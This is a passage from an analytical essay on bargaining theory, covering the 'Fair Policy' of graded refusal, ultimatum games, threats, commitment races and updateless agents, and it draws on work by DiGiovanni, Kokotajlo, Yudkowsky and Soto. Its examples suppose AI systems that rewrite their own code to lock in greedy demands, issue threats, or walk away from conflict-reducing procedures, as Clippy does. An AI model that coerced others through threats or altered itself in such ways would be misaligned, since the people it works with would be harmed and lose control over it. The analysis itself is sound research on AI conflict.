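The belief matters if Bob also has a policy of not rewarding unfairness. He thinks Alice is being unfair when she insists on an even split, so he may give up the 6 cents and hold out for 6 dollars, which she accepts about five times in six. Her rule still limits the damage from a modest disagreement like this one. The parties lose an average of 1.67 dollars, whereas under the flat rule they would lose all 10. If Bob thought he deserved 8 dollars, they would lose an average of about 3.75.

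Disagreements can easily be larger than a dollar in ten. Stastny and colleagues describe a choice between two activities, one that gives the players 4 and 1 and another that gives them 2 each. Suppose the first player insists on the activity with the larger total, while the second thinks equal payoffs are fair. To keep the first player from gaining by insisting, the second must go along less than half the time, since going along half the time would give the first player 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as the equal activity. So at least half of these encounters end with nothing for either player, although both are sincere.

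One reply is that the parties can learn from their refusals. The children in *planecrash* play repeatedly and come to share an idea of fairness, so they refuse each other less and less. That is plausible for people who will deal with each other for years and have no reason to pretend. But if Bob is a stranger and Alice moves toward his view whenever she has refused him often, he can gain by pretending to believe that he deserves 8. If she never moves, they keep losing money over an honest disagreement.

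The even split depends on what Alice considers fair, not on the arithmetic. If she decided that Bob's fair share was 1 dollar, she could accept each larger demand *d* with a probability just under 1/*d*. His best response would then be to demand 1 dollar and leave her 9. The online essay *The Ultimatum Game* describes a blunter version with $100 at stake. The responder proves to the proposer that a contract will destroy $1,000 of the responder's money if the responder accepts less than $99, so the proposer can have only $1 or nothing.

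Not every greedy schedule works this well. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggests that the responder accept with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Bob's best response is then to offer Alice two thirds of the money. She accepts that offer only 4/9 of the time, so she expects 2.96 dollars, less than she would get from an even split. Another commenter replies that she could fix this flaw, and that a greedy schedule would then succeed against anyone who just best-responds.

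If Alice were certain that Bob would best-respond, and cared only about money, she would choose a greedy policy over the Fair Policy. She may stop at 5 because she values fairness for its own sake, or because she doubts that Bob will accept a worse deal. DiGiovanni's essay supports the second reason by arguing that a wider range of agents will accept fair demands, because such demands treat the parties symmetrically. This is a good reason for choosing 5, but it depends on Bob having standards of his own, and if he has them, he may not best-respond.

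### When the other side can make a second offer

So far, a refusal has ended the game. If Bob can make another offer after a refusal, he can exploit the Fair Policy. Say he first demands $9, and Alice accepts half the time. If she refuses, he proposes an even split, which she always accepts. He expects 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $5 = $7, and she expects $3. The parties waste nothing, but Alice's randomization no longer deters Bob because a refusal costs him only the difference between $9 and $5.

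Bob can do even better if Alice treats each offer separately and applies the rule at its limit. He can start at 9 and come down a dollar at a time until she accepts. We can calculate what this is worth by working backward from his last demand, 5, which gets him 5. If he demands 6 first, he expects 5 from that demand, plus a one-in-six chance of falling back on 5, for a total of 5.83. Starting at 7 is worth 6.67, starting at 8 is worth 7.50, and starting at 9 is worth 8.33. That leaves Alice with an expected 1.67, less than the 2 she would get by accepting a single demand of 8.

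She could stop this gradual descent by refusing every further unfair offer after turning one down. But Bob could still drop straight from 9 to 5. To remove his profit, she has to account for *V*, the amount he expects to get after a refusal. An opening demand of *d* is now worth *pd* + (1 − *p*)*V* to him, which is below 5 only if *p* is less than (5 − *V*)/(*d* − *V*). If a refusal ends the game, *V* is zero and the limit on *p* is 5/*d*, as before. If he can always fall back on an even split, *V* is 5 and the limit is zero, so she must refuse every unfair opening demand.

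Delay helps Alice only if it is costly. Suppose the pot shrinks from 10 dollars to 8 after a refusal and the parties then split it evenly, so that *V* is 4. If she accepts an opening demand of 9 half the time, Bob still expects 6.50. She must accept it less than 20 percent of the time to make a fair opening his best choice.

*The Ultimatum Game* analyzes a longer version, in which $100 shrinks by $2 after each refusal and the same player makes every offer, always in whole dollars. Reasoning back from the last $2, it concludes that the proposer should offer an even split at once. At $2, the responder will take $1 over nothing. At $4, the responder can get $1 by waiting, so the proposer has to offer $2, and the responder's share grows by a dollar at each earlier step until it reaches $50. This result depends on bargaining in whole dollars. With offers in cents, the responder's share would grow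 by only a cent at each step, and the same reasoning would give the responder 50 cents out of $100.

The most direct fix is for Alice to explain her rule, refuse all of Bob's unfair opening offers, and randomize only when deciding whether to accept his final offer. This works if she can tell which offer is final. Bob has an incentive to call his demand of 9 final, because she will then accept it more than half the time, and he can still offer an even split if she refuses. She could hold him to his word by committing to walk away for good after refusing a "final" offer, even if he returns with a fair one.

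Walking away for good can also make Alice miss a deal that would benefit both her and Bob. Bob may return with a better offer for an honest reason. Perhaps he tried to sell to someone else and got less than he had hoped, or he learned something about what the goods are worth. Alice would have committed to refusing his offer anyway. If she makes exceptions for honest reasons, Bob can claim to have one even when he doesn't.

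## Why a party that refuses to be exploited does not condition on the other

The Fair Policy gets Alice an even split if Bob bases his demand on her rule. But Alice had a good reason for not basing her rule on Bob's policy, and DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that Bob may have a similar reason for not basing his demand on her rule. DiGiovanni ranks overlooking this possibility as the most important mistake the essay discusses, given how common it is.

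The argument has four steps:

1. The Fair Policy leads Bob to make a fair demand if he chooses his policy as a function of Alice's and best-responds.
2. Alice does not choose her policy as a function of Bob's, because he could then exploit her by committing to a greedy demand.
3. Bob can reason in a similar way. He may expect many people to give in to a demand that nothing can change, and commit to one without regard to what Alice has done.
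4. Alice should therefore not be extremely confident that Bob will best-respond.

DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and does not claim that counterparts never best-respond. The danger is that Bob fixes his policy without regard to Alice's, as she does with his, but demands 8. The argument does not depend on Bob mirroring Alice. If she could count on that, she would only have to demand 5 and he would do the same.

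Moderate doubt that Bob will best-respond need not change Alice's decision. Refusing 8 outright still earns her more than accepting it if over 40 percent of the people who would otherwise demand 8 best-respond to her refusal. DiGiovanni argues against a stronger belief, that AI systems capable of high-stakes bargaining would always avoid catastrophic conflict by committing to fair demands. That belief would be true only if practically every counterpart best-responded or was fair of its own accord.

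### Reacting to a demand and conditioning on a policy

Under the Fair Policy, Alice's response depends on Bob's demand but not on the policy that produced it. She always accepts a demand of 5 and accepts a demand of 8 only 61.5 percent of the time, and she fixed those percentages in advance.

To condition on Bob's policy, she would find out what he has committed to before choosing her own rule. If he has committed to demanding 8 dollars, her best response is to accept everything, and he gets it every time. If Bob knows that she chooses her rule this way, he has a reason to commit to 8, even if he would otherwise have asked for 5.

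The table shows Alice's average payoff in dollars against different kinds of Bob.

| What Bob does | Alice keeps the Fair Policy | Alice reads Bob's policy and best-responds |
|---|---|---|
| Demands 5 whatever she does | 5 | 5 |
| Demands 8 whatever she does | 1.23 | 2 |
| Finds out how she chooses, then commits to whatever pays him most | 5 | 2 |

Conditioning on Bob's policy gains Alice 77 cents if he was going to demand 8 anyway, but costs her 3 dollars if he adapts to how she chooses.

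Bob has a similar choice. Committing to 8 without reading Alice's policy costs him only 8 cents on average if she follows the Fair Policy, and gains him 3 dollars if she adapts to him.

A reader of the 2023 essay suggested that a party might avoid making a high demand because it can see from the other side's code that the other side will refuse. DiGiovanni replied that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head." A party that has committed to a high demand can equally expect others to see the commitment and ask only for what is left.

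In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) concludes that a responder who holds out for $9 will get it from a proposer who adapts. He leaves open the case in which both players reason like this responder, writing that it "seems less straightforward."

### How looking or giving way can cost Bob

DiGiovanni's later essay *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains in more detail what Bob could lose by conditioning on Alice's policy. The explanation is easiest to follow in the symmetrical ultimatum game described in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, where each player names a whole number of dollars. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to name an amount for them.

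Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before he submits his own. Reading it seems to be in his interest, because he can then name an amount that fits with hers. But Alice can guess that someone who reads her program probably means to adapt to it, and so will probably concede. This gives her a reason to write a program that names 8 if Bob reads it before submitting his own, and 5 if he does not.

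Bob can work this out without reading her program. If he reads it, he avoids a clash but probably ends up with 2 dollars. If he doesn't read it and names 5, he gets 5 dollars if her program names 5 or less against someone who hasn't read it, and nothing otherwise. He does better not to read it if he thinks his chance of getting the 5 dollars is above 40 percent. He might name more than 5 if he thinks her program is likely to name a low enough number.

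Alice can get the same result if her program can't detect whether Bob has looked. DiGiovanni notes that she could monitor the server, wait until Bob has read what is there, and only then lock in a program that makes high demands. Bob could also read the program and act as if he hadn't, as might an "updateless" agent, which follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything. But then reading the program gains him nothing.

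Penalizing Bob for looking is a gamble for Alice, because he might read her program, name 5 anyway and leave them both with nothing. Suppose everyone who looks would have agreed to an even split, but only a fraction *r* of them will concede 8 dollars. Demanding 8 from them is then worth 8*r* to her on average, compared with 5 for an even split, so she gains only if *r* is above 62.5 percent. She would not try it if she doubted that people best-respond. But if she is confident that anyone who sees her policy will best-respond, she has every reason to demand 8 from those who look. Her confidence then gives Bob, if he knows about it, every reason not to look, which would help make the best-response assumption false.

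Bob could instead submit his program without looking at Alice's, but have it check for a clash when the two programs run. It might start by naming 8 and lower its demand if that is incompatible with Alice's. Against a program that always names 5, it would settle at 5. But Alice has a reason to write a program that names 8 whenever Bob's is one that yields, and his would then settle at 2. If he foresees this and is willing to risk a clash, he will submit a program that doesn't yield.

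Some programs can react to a clash without inviting larger demands. DiGiovanni mentions "renegotiation programs", which reconsider only if the other side demands no more than it would have demanded from a program that never reconsiders. If Alice raised her demand to take advantage of such a program, it would not reconsider.

The 2023 essay applies similar reasoning to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal of declining offers. Each side first proposes the outcome it considers fair, then others that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, it might propose 100 for itself and 100 for the other side, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is badly skewed, the two series should meet before the parties resort to conflict, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier offer.

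DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, that could agree to use this procedure. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without it, and does not mind a conflict very much. It also expects Friendly to demand more once both know that the procedure will prevent the worst outcome. So Clippy opts out. Friendly could commit to demanding no more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is harder than checking most other commitments.

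In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni prefers this kind of explanation to the statement that Bob "doesn't want to be exploited", although the 2023 essay used similar wording. That statement does not specify what Bob expects to lose or why. A dislike of exploitation would also justify Alice's commitment but not Bob's, because he gets 5 dollars if he adapts to the Fair Policy and so is not exploited. As the server example shows, he might still refuse to look because he expects to get less if he does.

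The vaguer wording can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose Alice has committed to take part in an arrangement that would make a failed negotiation less harmful to both her and Bob. Someone who thinks Bob always wants to move first might predict that he will ignore her offer, because considering it would mean moving second. DiGiovanni doesn't find that convincing, because Bob has a reason to ignore the offer only if he expects to do worse by taking that particular information into account.

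By the same reasoning, Bob's reluctance to look should depend on whether Alice could detect or anticipate his looking. If she could do neither and has already locked in her program, he loses nothing by reading it and responding to it. The objection is strongest when each side can monitor the other or predict how it will choose. Both sides may then want to bind themselves before they learn anything. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents who care only about consequences can come to want to commit as soon as possible.

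### Whether the two sides face the same choice

James Faville, an associate of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, puts the objection in terms of threats. A target and a threatener each have to decide whether their strategy will depend on the other's. A target whose strategy doesn't depend on the threatener's gives threateners who adapt to it a reason to leave it alone, but a threatener can give targets who adapt a reason to give in by staying fixed in the same way. At first sight, neither has a better claim to be the one who stays fixed.

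Faville counts both the Fair Policy and refusing every threat as strategies that do not depend on the other side. The equivalent for a threatener is to threaten anyone who has an incentive to give in, whatever refusal strategy they have adopted.

Faville also describes a target whose strategy does depend on the threatener's. This target refuses more often if the threatener accurately predicted the refusal before deciding whether to threaten, and less often if the threatener made no such prediction. This avoids some pointless fights with threateners who would not have been deterred, but it also gives threateners an incentive not to predict the target's response.

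The symmetry may break down if one side has another advantage. Faville suggests that targets may be able to cooperate. If they all refuse, a threatener cannot profit by searching for one who will give in. In a 2023 essay, DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favor agents who value symmetric ideas of fairness for their own sake. If Bob had such values, he might demand 5 without considering Alice's policy.

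The payoffs of the ten-dollar game also favor Alice if she refuses unfair demands outright. Committing to refuse a demand of 8 risks 2 dollars to gain 3, so she has to think Bob is more than 40 percent likely to yield. Committing to demand 8 risks 5 dollars to gain 3, so Bob has to think she is more than 62.5 percent likely to yield. For any demand *d* above 5, her threshold of (10 − *d*)/5 is lower than his threshold of 5/*d*.

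Under the Fair Policy, Bob has this advantage instead. Alice risks 77 cents to gain 3 dollars, so she needs to think he is at least 20 percent likely to yield, while Bob needs only a 3 percent chance that she will accept everything.

Bob also has an advantage if he has less to lose from a conflict. Suppose he can get 4 dollars elsewhere if Alice turns him down, and she still considers 5 his fair share. If he commits to demanding 8 and she refuses outright, he ends up only 1 dollar worse off than if he had asked for 5, so the demand is worthwhile if he thinks she is more than 25 percent likely to yield. Clippy's indifference to conflict has the same effect. DiGiovanni grants that hawkish demands are riskier than fair ones and does not expect them to be the norm. But many kinds of minds are possible, and some AI systems may have values that make the risk worth taking.

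Faville sees potential advantages on both sides and is not persuaded that the target's are strong enough to make the problem unimportant. Faville also mentions a separate argument that agents who can see into each other's workings should be able to avoid most of the harm from carrying out threats, even if they cannot stop one another from making them. If that is right, symmetry would do less damage, but Alice would still have no guarantee of an even split.

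### Stones, rocks and boulders

Some counterparts cannot adapt to Alice. Suppose she has to bargain with a stone that has "Threat" written on it. Defenders of graded refusal recommend that she accept its demand with the same probability as if a person had made it, because if she always gave in to stones, people who wanted her money would send them.

But she should swerve every time if a boulder rolls toward her car or an animal runs into the road. In the game of Chicken described earlier, the graded rule would have her drive straight 3 percent of the time. If she knew nothing about the other side's payoffs, the only sure way to deny it a profit would be never to swerve. Applying that rule to a boulder would be absurd, because a boulder has no payoffs.

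The usual reply is to ask whether her refusal could make such threats less common. Boulders that fall naturally do so no matter what drivers do, so swerving does not attract more of them. But if someone pushes a boulder because drivers swerve, swerving encourages them to push another. The same test separates threats from actions the other party would take anyway. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying, in order to rent to someone who will, is not making a threat in this sense, so the tenant has no reason to refuse to pay on principle.

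To apply this test, Alice has to know where the boulder came from, and a person who pushes boulders has an incentive to make them look natural. A company can do something similar by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate, such as a customer service agent whose job is to refuse refunds and who can't refer the complaint to anyone else. The agent won't change the offer however Alice responds. Alice's defenders reply that she is bargaining with the company, which chose to send someone with those instructions. That identifies the right opponent, but her refusal will influence the company only if, when it writes the instructions, it considers how customers like her will respond.

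*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* illustrates the problem with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The other player in the symmetrical ultimatum game follows logical decision theory (LDT), under which agents choose as if they were deciding the output of their reasoning wherever it occurs, including in other people's predictions of them. In the example, this player sees that the rock's demand is fixed at $9 and asks for $1. The rock gets $9, although an LDT player facing a copy of itself could expect at most $5.

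Someone who read this example and decided to act like the rock would fail, because the LDT player would recognize the decision as an attempt to exploit it and would refuse. It would refuse a robot built to name 9 for the same reason. In the words of the post, "Only a truly natural $9 rock can win." Two players who both name 9 can therefore get different results, depending on how they came to name it.

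The post then proves that no agent does best against every opponent. If an agent X always names 1 against the rock, the rock gets $9 from X, whereas X averages at most $5 against itself by symmetry, so the rock does better than X when the opponent is X. If X sometimes names more than 1 against the rock, X averages less than $1 in that game, and an agent that always names 1 would do better.

One reader objects that the example is unfair to LDT because the payoffs depend on what kind of agent a player is, not just on what it does. A graded refuser would also hold the rock to slightly less than $5 on average. Both points are reasonable, but the second concerns the rock's payoff, not Alice's. With graded refusal, Alice would earn about 55 cents on average when the rock demands $9, compared with a dollar if she always accepted. If the rock is natural, she gives up 45 cents and deters nobody. The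 proof means that her best policy depends on how many natural and manufactured rocks she expects to meet, but it does not establish that she should give in.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that rocklike agents would have little power in practice, because they would either be stupid or be the creations of more intelligent agents, who would be the real parties to the bargain. A reader adds that when Alice refuses a rock's demand, she is punishing the earlier decision to become a rock. If greedy agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, people would come to suspect every rock and refuse its demands, so hiding their origins would stop working.

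This reply restores part of the asymmetry, since Bob cannot escape the consequences of a greedy demand just by destroying his ability to change it. But Alice's refusals make rocks less common only if people take those refusals into account when deciding whether to make a rock, which is the best-response assumption again. If Bob can choose his demand without conditioning on her policy, he can also decide to become a rock without conditioning on it.

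Rock makers could learn from experience what they had not foreseen, as long as they bargain often and notice their losses. In a single high-stakes encounter, they have no chance to learn. If Alice refuses unfair demands outright, a rock that demands 8 dollars costs its maker 5 dollars compared with a fair demand, which is hard to miss. Under the Fair Policy it costs 8 cents on average, and an occasional win against someone who always gives in would easily make up for that.

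On April 13, the 2025 post gave its proposed solution a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later it reported a potentially fatal flaw. Alice could refuse rocks in general but make an exception for any agent that became a rock before realizing she would do so. The exception spares her some costly refusals, and it seems not to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who acted on knowledge of it. But if she adopts it, an agent that commits to a greedy demand without knowing her policy will get what it demands. The post suggests a possible solution, which is that even a much simpler agent might be able to imagine parts of Alice's reasoning, and so be influenced by her refusals without being able to simulate her in full.

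## When the counterpart commits before seeing the policy

Bob may commit to a demand without knowing Alice's policy, even if he didn't deliberately avoid learning it. He may have committed before she had a policy, or before he could find out what it was. When he learns that she refuses unfair demands, he may wish he had asked for 5 dollars, but a binding commitment prevents him from changing his demand.

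Bob's demand was then a mistake ex post, but whether it was also a mistake ex ante depends on what he expected Alice to do. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that agents with extreme enough preferences or beliefs might find the risk of conflict worth taking while they are unsure about each other. If Bob expects Alice to follow the Fair Policy, his beliefs don't have to be extreme for him to find that risk worth taking.

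### Bob's decision

Suppose Bob must commit before he learns Alice's policy. He assigns probability *r* to a policy of accepting every demand, and otherwise expects the Fair Policy, under which she accepts a demand of 8 dollars 61.5 percent of the time. As calculated earlier, he does better to demand 8 dollars once *r* exceeds about 2.6 percent.

If he estimates *r* at 10 percent, demanding 8 dollars earns him an average of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4.92 = 5.23 dollars, 23 cents more than a fair demand. By the same estimate, Alice's average falls from 5 dollars to 1.31, and there is a 35 percent chance that neither of them gets anything.

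Bob would do even better to demand 9, which is worth 5.32 dollars to him if the Alice who accepts everything would also accept that. Under the Fair Policy, every unfair demand is worth slightly less than 5 dollars to him, so unfair demands differ mainly in what they earn from someone who gives in. If he thinks an unfair demand is worth making, he has reason to demand as much as he thinks such a person would accept.

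If Bob expects flat refusal from anyone who resists, *r* must exceed 62.5 percent. The table shows some policies between these two. Its last two columns give the result if Bob demands 8 and Alice actually follows the policy in that row.

| How often a resisting Alice accepts 8 | Bob demands 8 if *r* is above | Alice's average | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 2.6% | 1.23 | 38.5% |
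| 50% | 25% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 0.80 | 60% |
| 20% | 53.1% | 0.40 | 80% |
| Never | 62.5% | 0 | 100% |

Bob commits without seeing Alice's policy, so only the policy he expects can deter him. If he expects the Fair Policy but thinks there is a 3 percent chance that she accepts everything, that chance is enough to make him demand 8. If she actually refuses every demand for 8, both get nothing. If he instead expects flat refusal and she is actually gentle, he will probably demand 5, and she never has to refuse.

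Alice and everyone else who follows the Fair Policy therefore benefit if a few other people refuse high demands outright and Bob can't tell who they are. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Alice refuses 8 outright. He then does better to demand 8 only if the chance that she accepts everything is above 18.6 percent, instead of 2.6 percent. Each additional percentage point he assigns to outright refusal raises this threshold by about 1.6 points.

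Once Bob has demanded 8, Alice's refusals can't change his demand. Under the Fair Policy they cost her 77 cents on average, which is worth paying only if Bob foresaw them or if others who have yet to choose will hear about them.

### Commitment races

In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave this problem its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem*. The post uses "consequentialists" narrowly, to mean agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

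Here, an agent moves first if it commits before it has learned, or worked out, what the other has committed to. Clock time does not determine this, because each agent learns about the other at its own pace. Both agents can move first, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems mean to be fair. After thinking about game theory for a while, each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

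The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree when Alice and Bob split 10 dollars, but a small change makes them differ. Suppose Bob has no use for more than 6 of the 10 dollars. The Nash solution still gives each of them 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 6.25 and Bob 3.75, because the most she could get is 10 and the most he could get is 6. If Bob commits to the Nash solution and Alice commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 11.25 dollars, and each has grounds to accuse the other of bullying.

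One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would be wise to learn more before committing, but that each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. So they may commit before they have thought of the better option. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes a similar danger for early AI systems, which might commit before they have thought of some of the attitudes to fairness the other side could hold.

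Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have held it for long, and he asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she could. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

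DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026, gives a simpler example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. That delay alone can lead both to lock in incompatible demands, even if both are eager to look.

A hypothetical example shows when an AI would take this risk. Suppose that if only one AI locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both lock in, both get nothing, and if neither does, each gets 50. Let *x* be an AI's estimate of the chance that the other locks in during the delay. Its expected payoff is 60(1 − *x*) from locking in and 40*x* + 50(1 − *x*) from waiting, so locking in is better if *x* is below 20 percent. Both AIs can wrongly estimate that *x* is below 20 percent, in which case both lock in and get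 nothing.

Faster verification would leave less time for both AIs to commit before either can see the other's commitment, but each would therefore consider it safer to commit.

### Whether only foolish agents race

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky wrote that commitment races occur only between agents who in some sense "act like idiots" when they face a party that seems committed. He responds to an unfair demand with graded refusal, which nobody can get around by committing earlier. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had developed his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents must defect, and he recommended the same doubt about the idea that whoever commits first gets 9 dollars.

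If Alice follows the Fair Policy, demanding 6 is worth $4.94 to Bob whether he committed a minute ago or a year ago. A greedy commitment pays only if some people give in to it. But if Bob commits before he meets Alice, his choice depends on how many people he thinks will give in.

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning and said this was why the post was about consequentialists in the narrow sense. Agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but the AI systems people actually build might not. Experts asked what rationality is tend to describe theories that recommend best-responding. Developers could build such a theory into a system, or the system could pick it up early from its surroundings. It could also learn to reason this way because it works well in most situations, then get caught in a race before it could change itself.

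Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's approach to one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution should have, to rule out proposals he thought naive, which is much weaker than saying that only idiots race.

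Another commenter argued that Bob could use Yudkowsky's method one level up. Bob could check which split Alice considers fair and punish her in proportion to its distance from the split he considers fair. If she best-responded, she would adopt his view. Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said he would refuse any offer below 9 dollars from an opponent who tried this, however sophisticated the opponent became. The commenter replied that he would then lose the dollar he could have had, and that the opponent might have had good reason to expect him to give way.

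Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, since exploitation means the exploiter gains. DiGiovanni agreed, but thought this almost trivially true. If Alice follows the Fair Policy and Bob demands 8, he doesn't exploit her, because he loses slightly too, but she still loses much more. DiGiovanni added that Bob need not be obviously dumb to hurt them both, since he may be keeping a commitment he made for its expected benefits.

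The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in 1984. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave ends this by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and the threatener can see the change. Later, the threatener briefly forgets the change and repeats the old threat to get a coconut. The slave ignores it, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one. The slave's policy worked until the threatener forgot it, and a threatener who had never heard of it could have made the same fatal threat.

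The argument over timing resumed in 2026, when Mikhail Samin, who had written a defense of graded refusal, commented on DiGiovanni's agenda. He expected smart agents to solve the problem without much trouble. DiGiovanni summarized Samin's position as saying that it doesn't matter if others commit before Alice has decided anything, because committing to threaten someone who uses graded refusal would not be rational.

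DiGiovanni replied that Samin's argument does not address the problem. It shows that Bob's commitment is irrational if he knows Alice's policy, but when he committed, he might have thought that she "would use some other policy." Samin is right that graded refusal limits the damage and that Bob gains nothing from Alice by having committed early. But to conclude that Bob will not make the demand, one must also assume that he expected her policy.

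### Updateless agents

Some people hope to avoid commitment races with updatelessness, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning certain facts. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains it with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $450 on average (0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100), but once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. An updateless agent still pays after heads because that was the better plan before the toss, and it doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

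Being updateless seems to remove the need to rush to commit in bargaining. An updateless Alice can take her time, learn whatever is useful, and then do what an earlier and wiser version of herself would have wanted to commit to. She doesn't have to give in just because she learned that Bob committed first. In an "open-minded" version of updatelessness, she can even consider possibilities her earlier self hadn't thought of, such as another standard of fairness.

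*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that updateless reasoning could prevent commitments that fail to consider something basic. DiGiovanni thinks this requires two big assumptions: that an agent can reason this way at the critical moment, even though learning from evidence and acting on it works well almost everywhere else, and that it can convince the other side that it does. Even if both hold, two updateless agents would each avoid letting their choice depend on the other's demand. They would in effect be playing Chicken simultaneously, each choosing by its prior, the beliefs it held before learning about the other.

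In the Chicken game described earlier, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability *s* expects a payoff of 105*s* − 100 from going straight and *s* − 1 from swerving. Going straight is better if *s* is above 99/104, or 95.2 percent. Two updateless drivers who are each 97 percent sure that the other will swerve both go straight and crash. Each followed the best plan by their own priors, but being updateless did not make those priors accurate or compatible.

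Soto traces this to the trade-off Alice faces in deciding whether to condition on Bob's policy. A player who adapts to the other's choice never crashes but can be pressured into yielding, while one who ignores it risks a crash. The same trade-off applies to facts a player could discover just by thinking. A player who thinks about what the other is likely to do may reach a conclusion that makes them want to yield, and may regret having thought about it. To avoid this, they may commit early, based on a vague first impression.

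Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't fear information or refuse to learn it, because they respond to whatever they learn as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that describing such agents as scared had been a simplification. An agent still has to decide, from its prior, which information should influence its action. Letting more information influence its action helps it respond well in some situations but makes it exploitable in others. Agents with different priors will decide differently, so their policies may clash.

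Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't get around this. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent relies on its prior again. A reader suggested that an updateless driver who finds that the other has committed to going straight should also go straight just often enough to make the other regret the commitment. This is graded refusal again, and Soto asked why one should expect it to change the other player's behavior, since that player might be planning to punish any idea of fairness that differs too much from their own.

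Soto argues that much more intelligent agents would not necessarily find a way out, just as a Go program that gets better at beating humans does not find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would be better at cooperating but also at getting a little more than their share, and it is not obvious which ability would grow faster. In the long run, highly aggressive updateless agents might die out because they stake everything on their priors, although agents that always adapt might lose most of their resources to others. Soto leaves this open, and also considers it possible that superintelligent agents will find that most of the relevant thinking is safe.

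### Whether there is any hurry

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes the claim that agents have to commit before they have had time to think. It is about superintelligent agents that are far apart and influence each other only by simulating each other. Such an agent has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can put off reading as long as it likes. It also has to commit before it uses so much computing power on its decision that the other can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent. If both sides commit before looking, neither gains by committing an hour earlier, because the other is not waiting to see that commitment and give in to it.

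This is a good argument against haste, but two patient agents can still make incompatible demands. The post therefore adds a rule so that slightly incompatible demands cause only small losses. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49 percent, then another 0.5 percent for every 1 percent by which its own share falls short of 51. This second penalty triggers further rounds of destruction, which leave each side with 47 percent. Without the second penalty, a side could demand 70 percent, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

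An overlap of 2 percent destroys 6 percent of the pie. If the same rule applies to larger demands, and each side demands *d* percent, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. Two AIs that each demanded 60 percent would get 20 percent each, and if each demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The rule works well if both sides can guess fairly accurately what the other will demand. According to the post, superintelligent agents probably could, since they would understand their own biases and each other's.

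The author soon became less confident, conceding in an April 13 update that agents might not be able to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough for its threats to influence them. Three days later, after finding the flaw about rocks described earlier, the author claimed only that if both sides join the race and their commitments overlap a little, the rule may keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

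A better reply to DiGiovanni starts with what Bob believes before he has seen anything. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Kokotajlo observed that if an agent is confident that others will best-respond, it has a strong incentive to commit to a greedy demand. If it expects many of them to have defenses against exploitation, the incentive reverses, because greedy demands will waste resources and lead to fights, and others may join forces against it. Kokotajlo thinks such defenses will be common, since AI systems are unlikely to start out as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. He also points to the many ideas of fairness from evolution and culture that they could learn. If he is right, a greedy commitment would often be a mistake ex ante as well.

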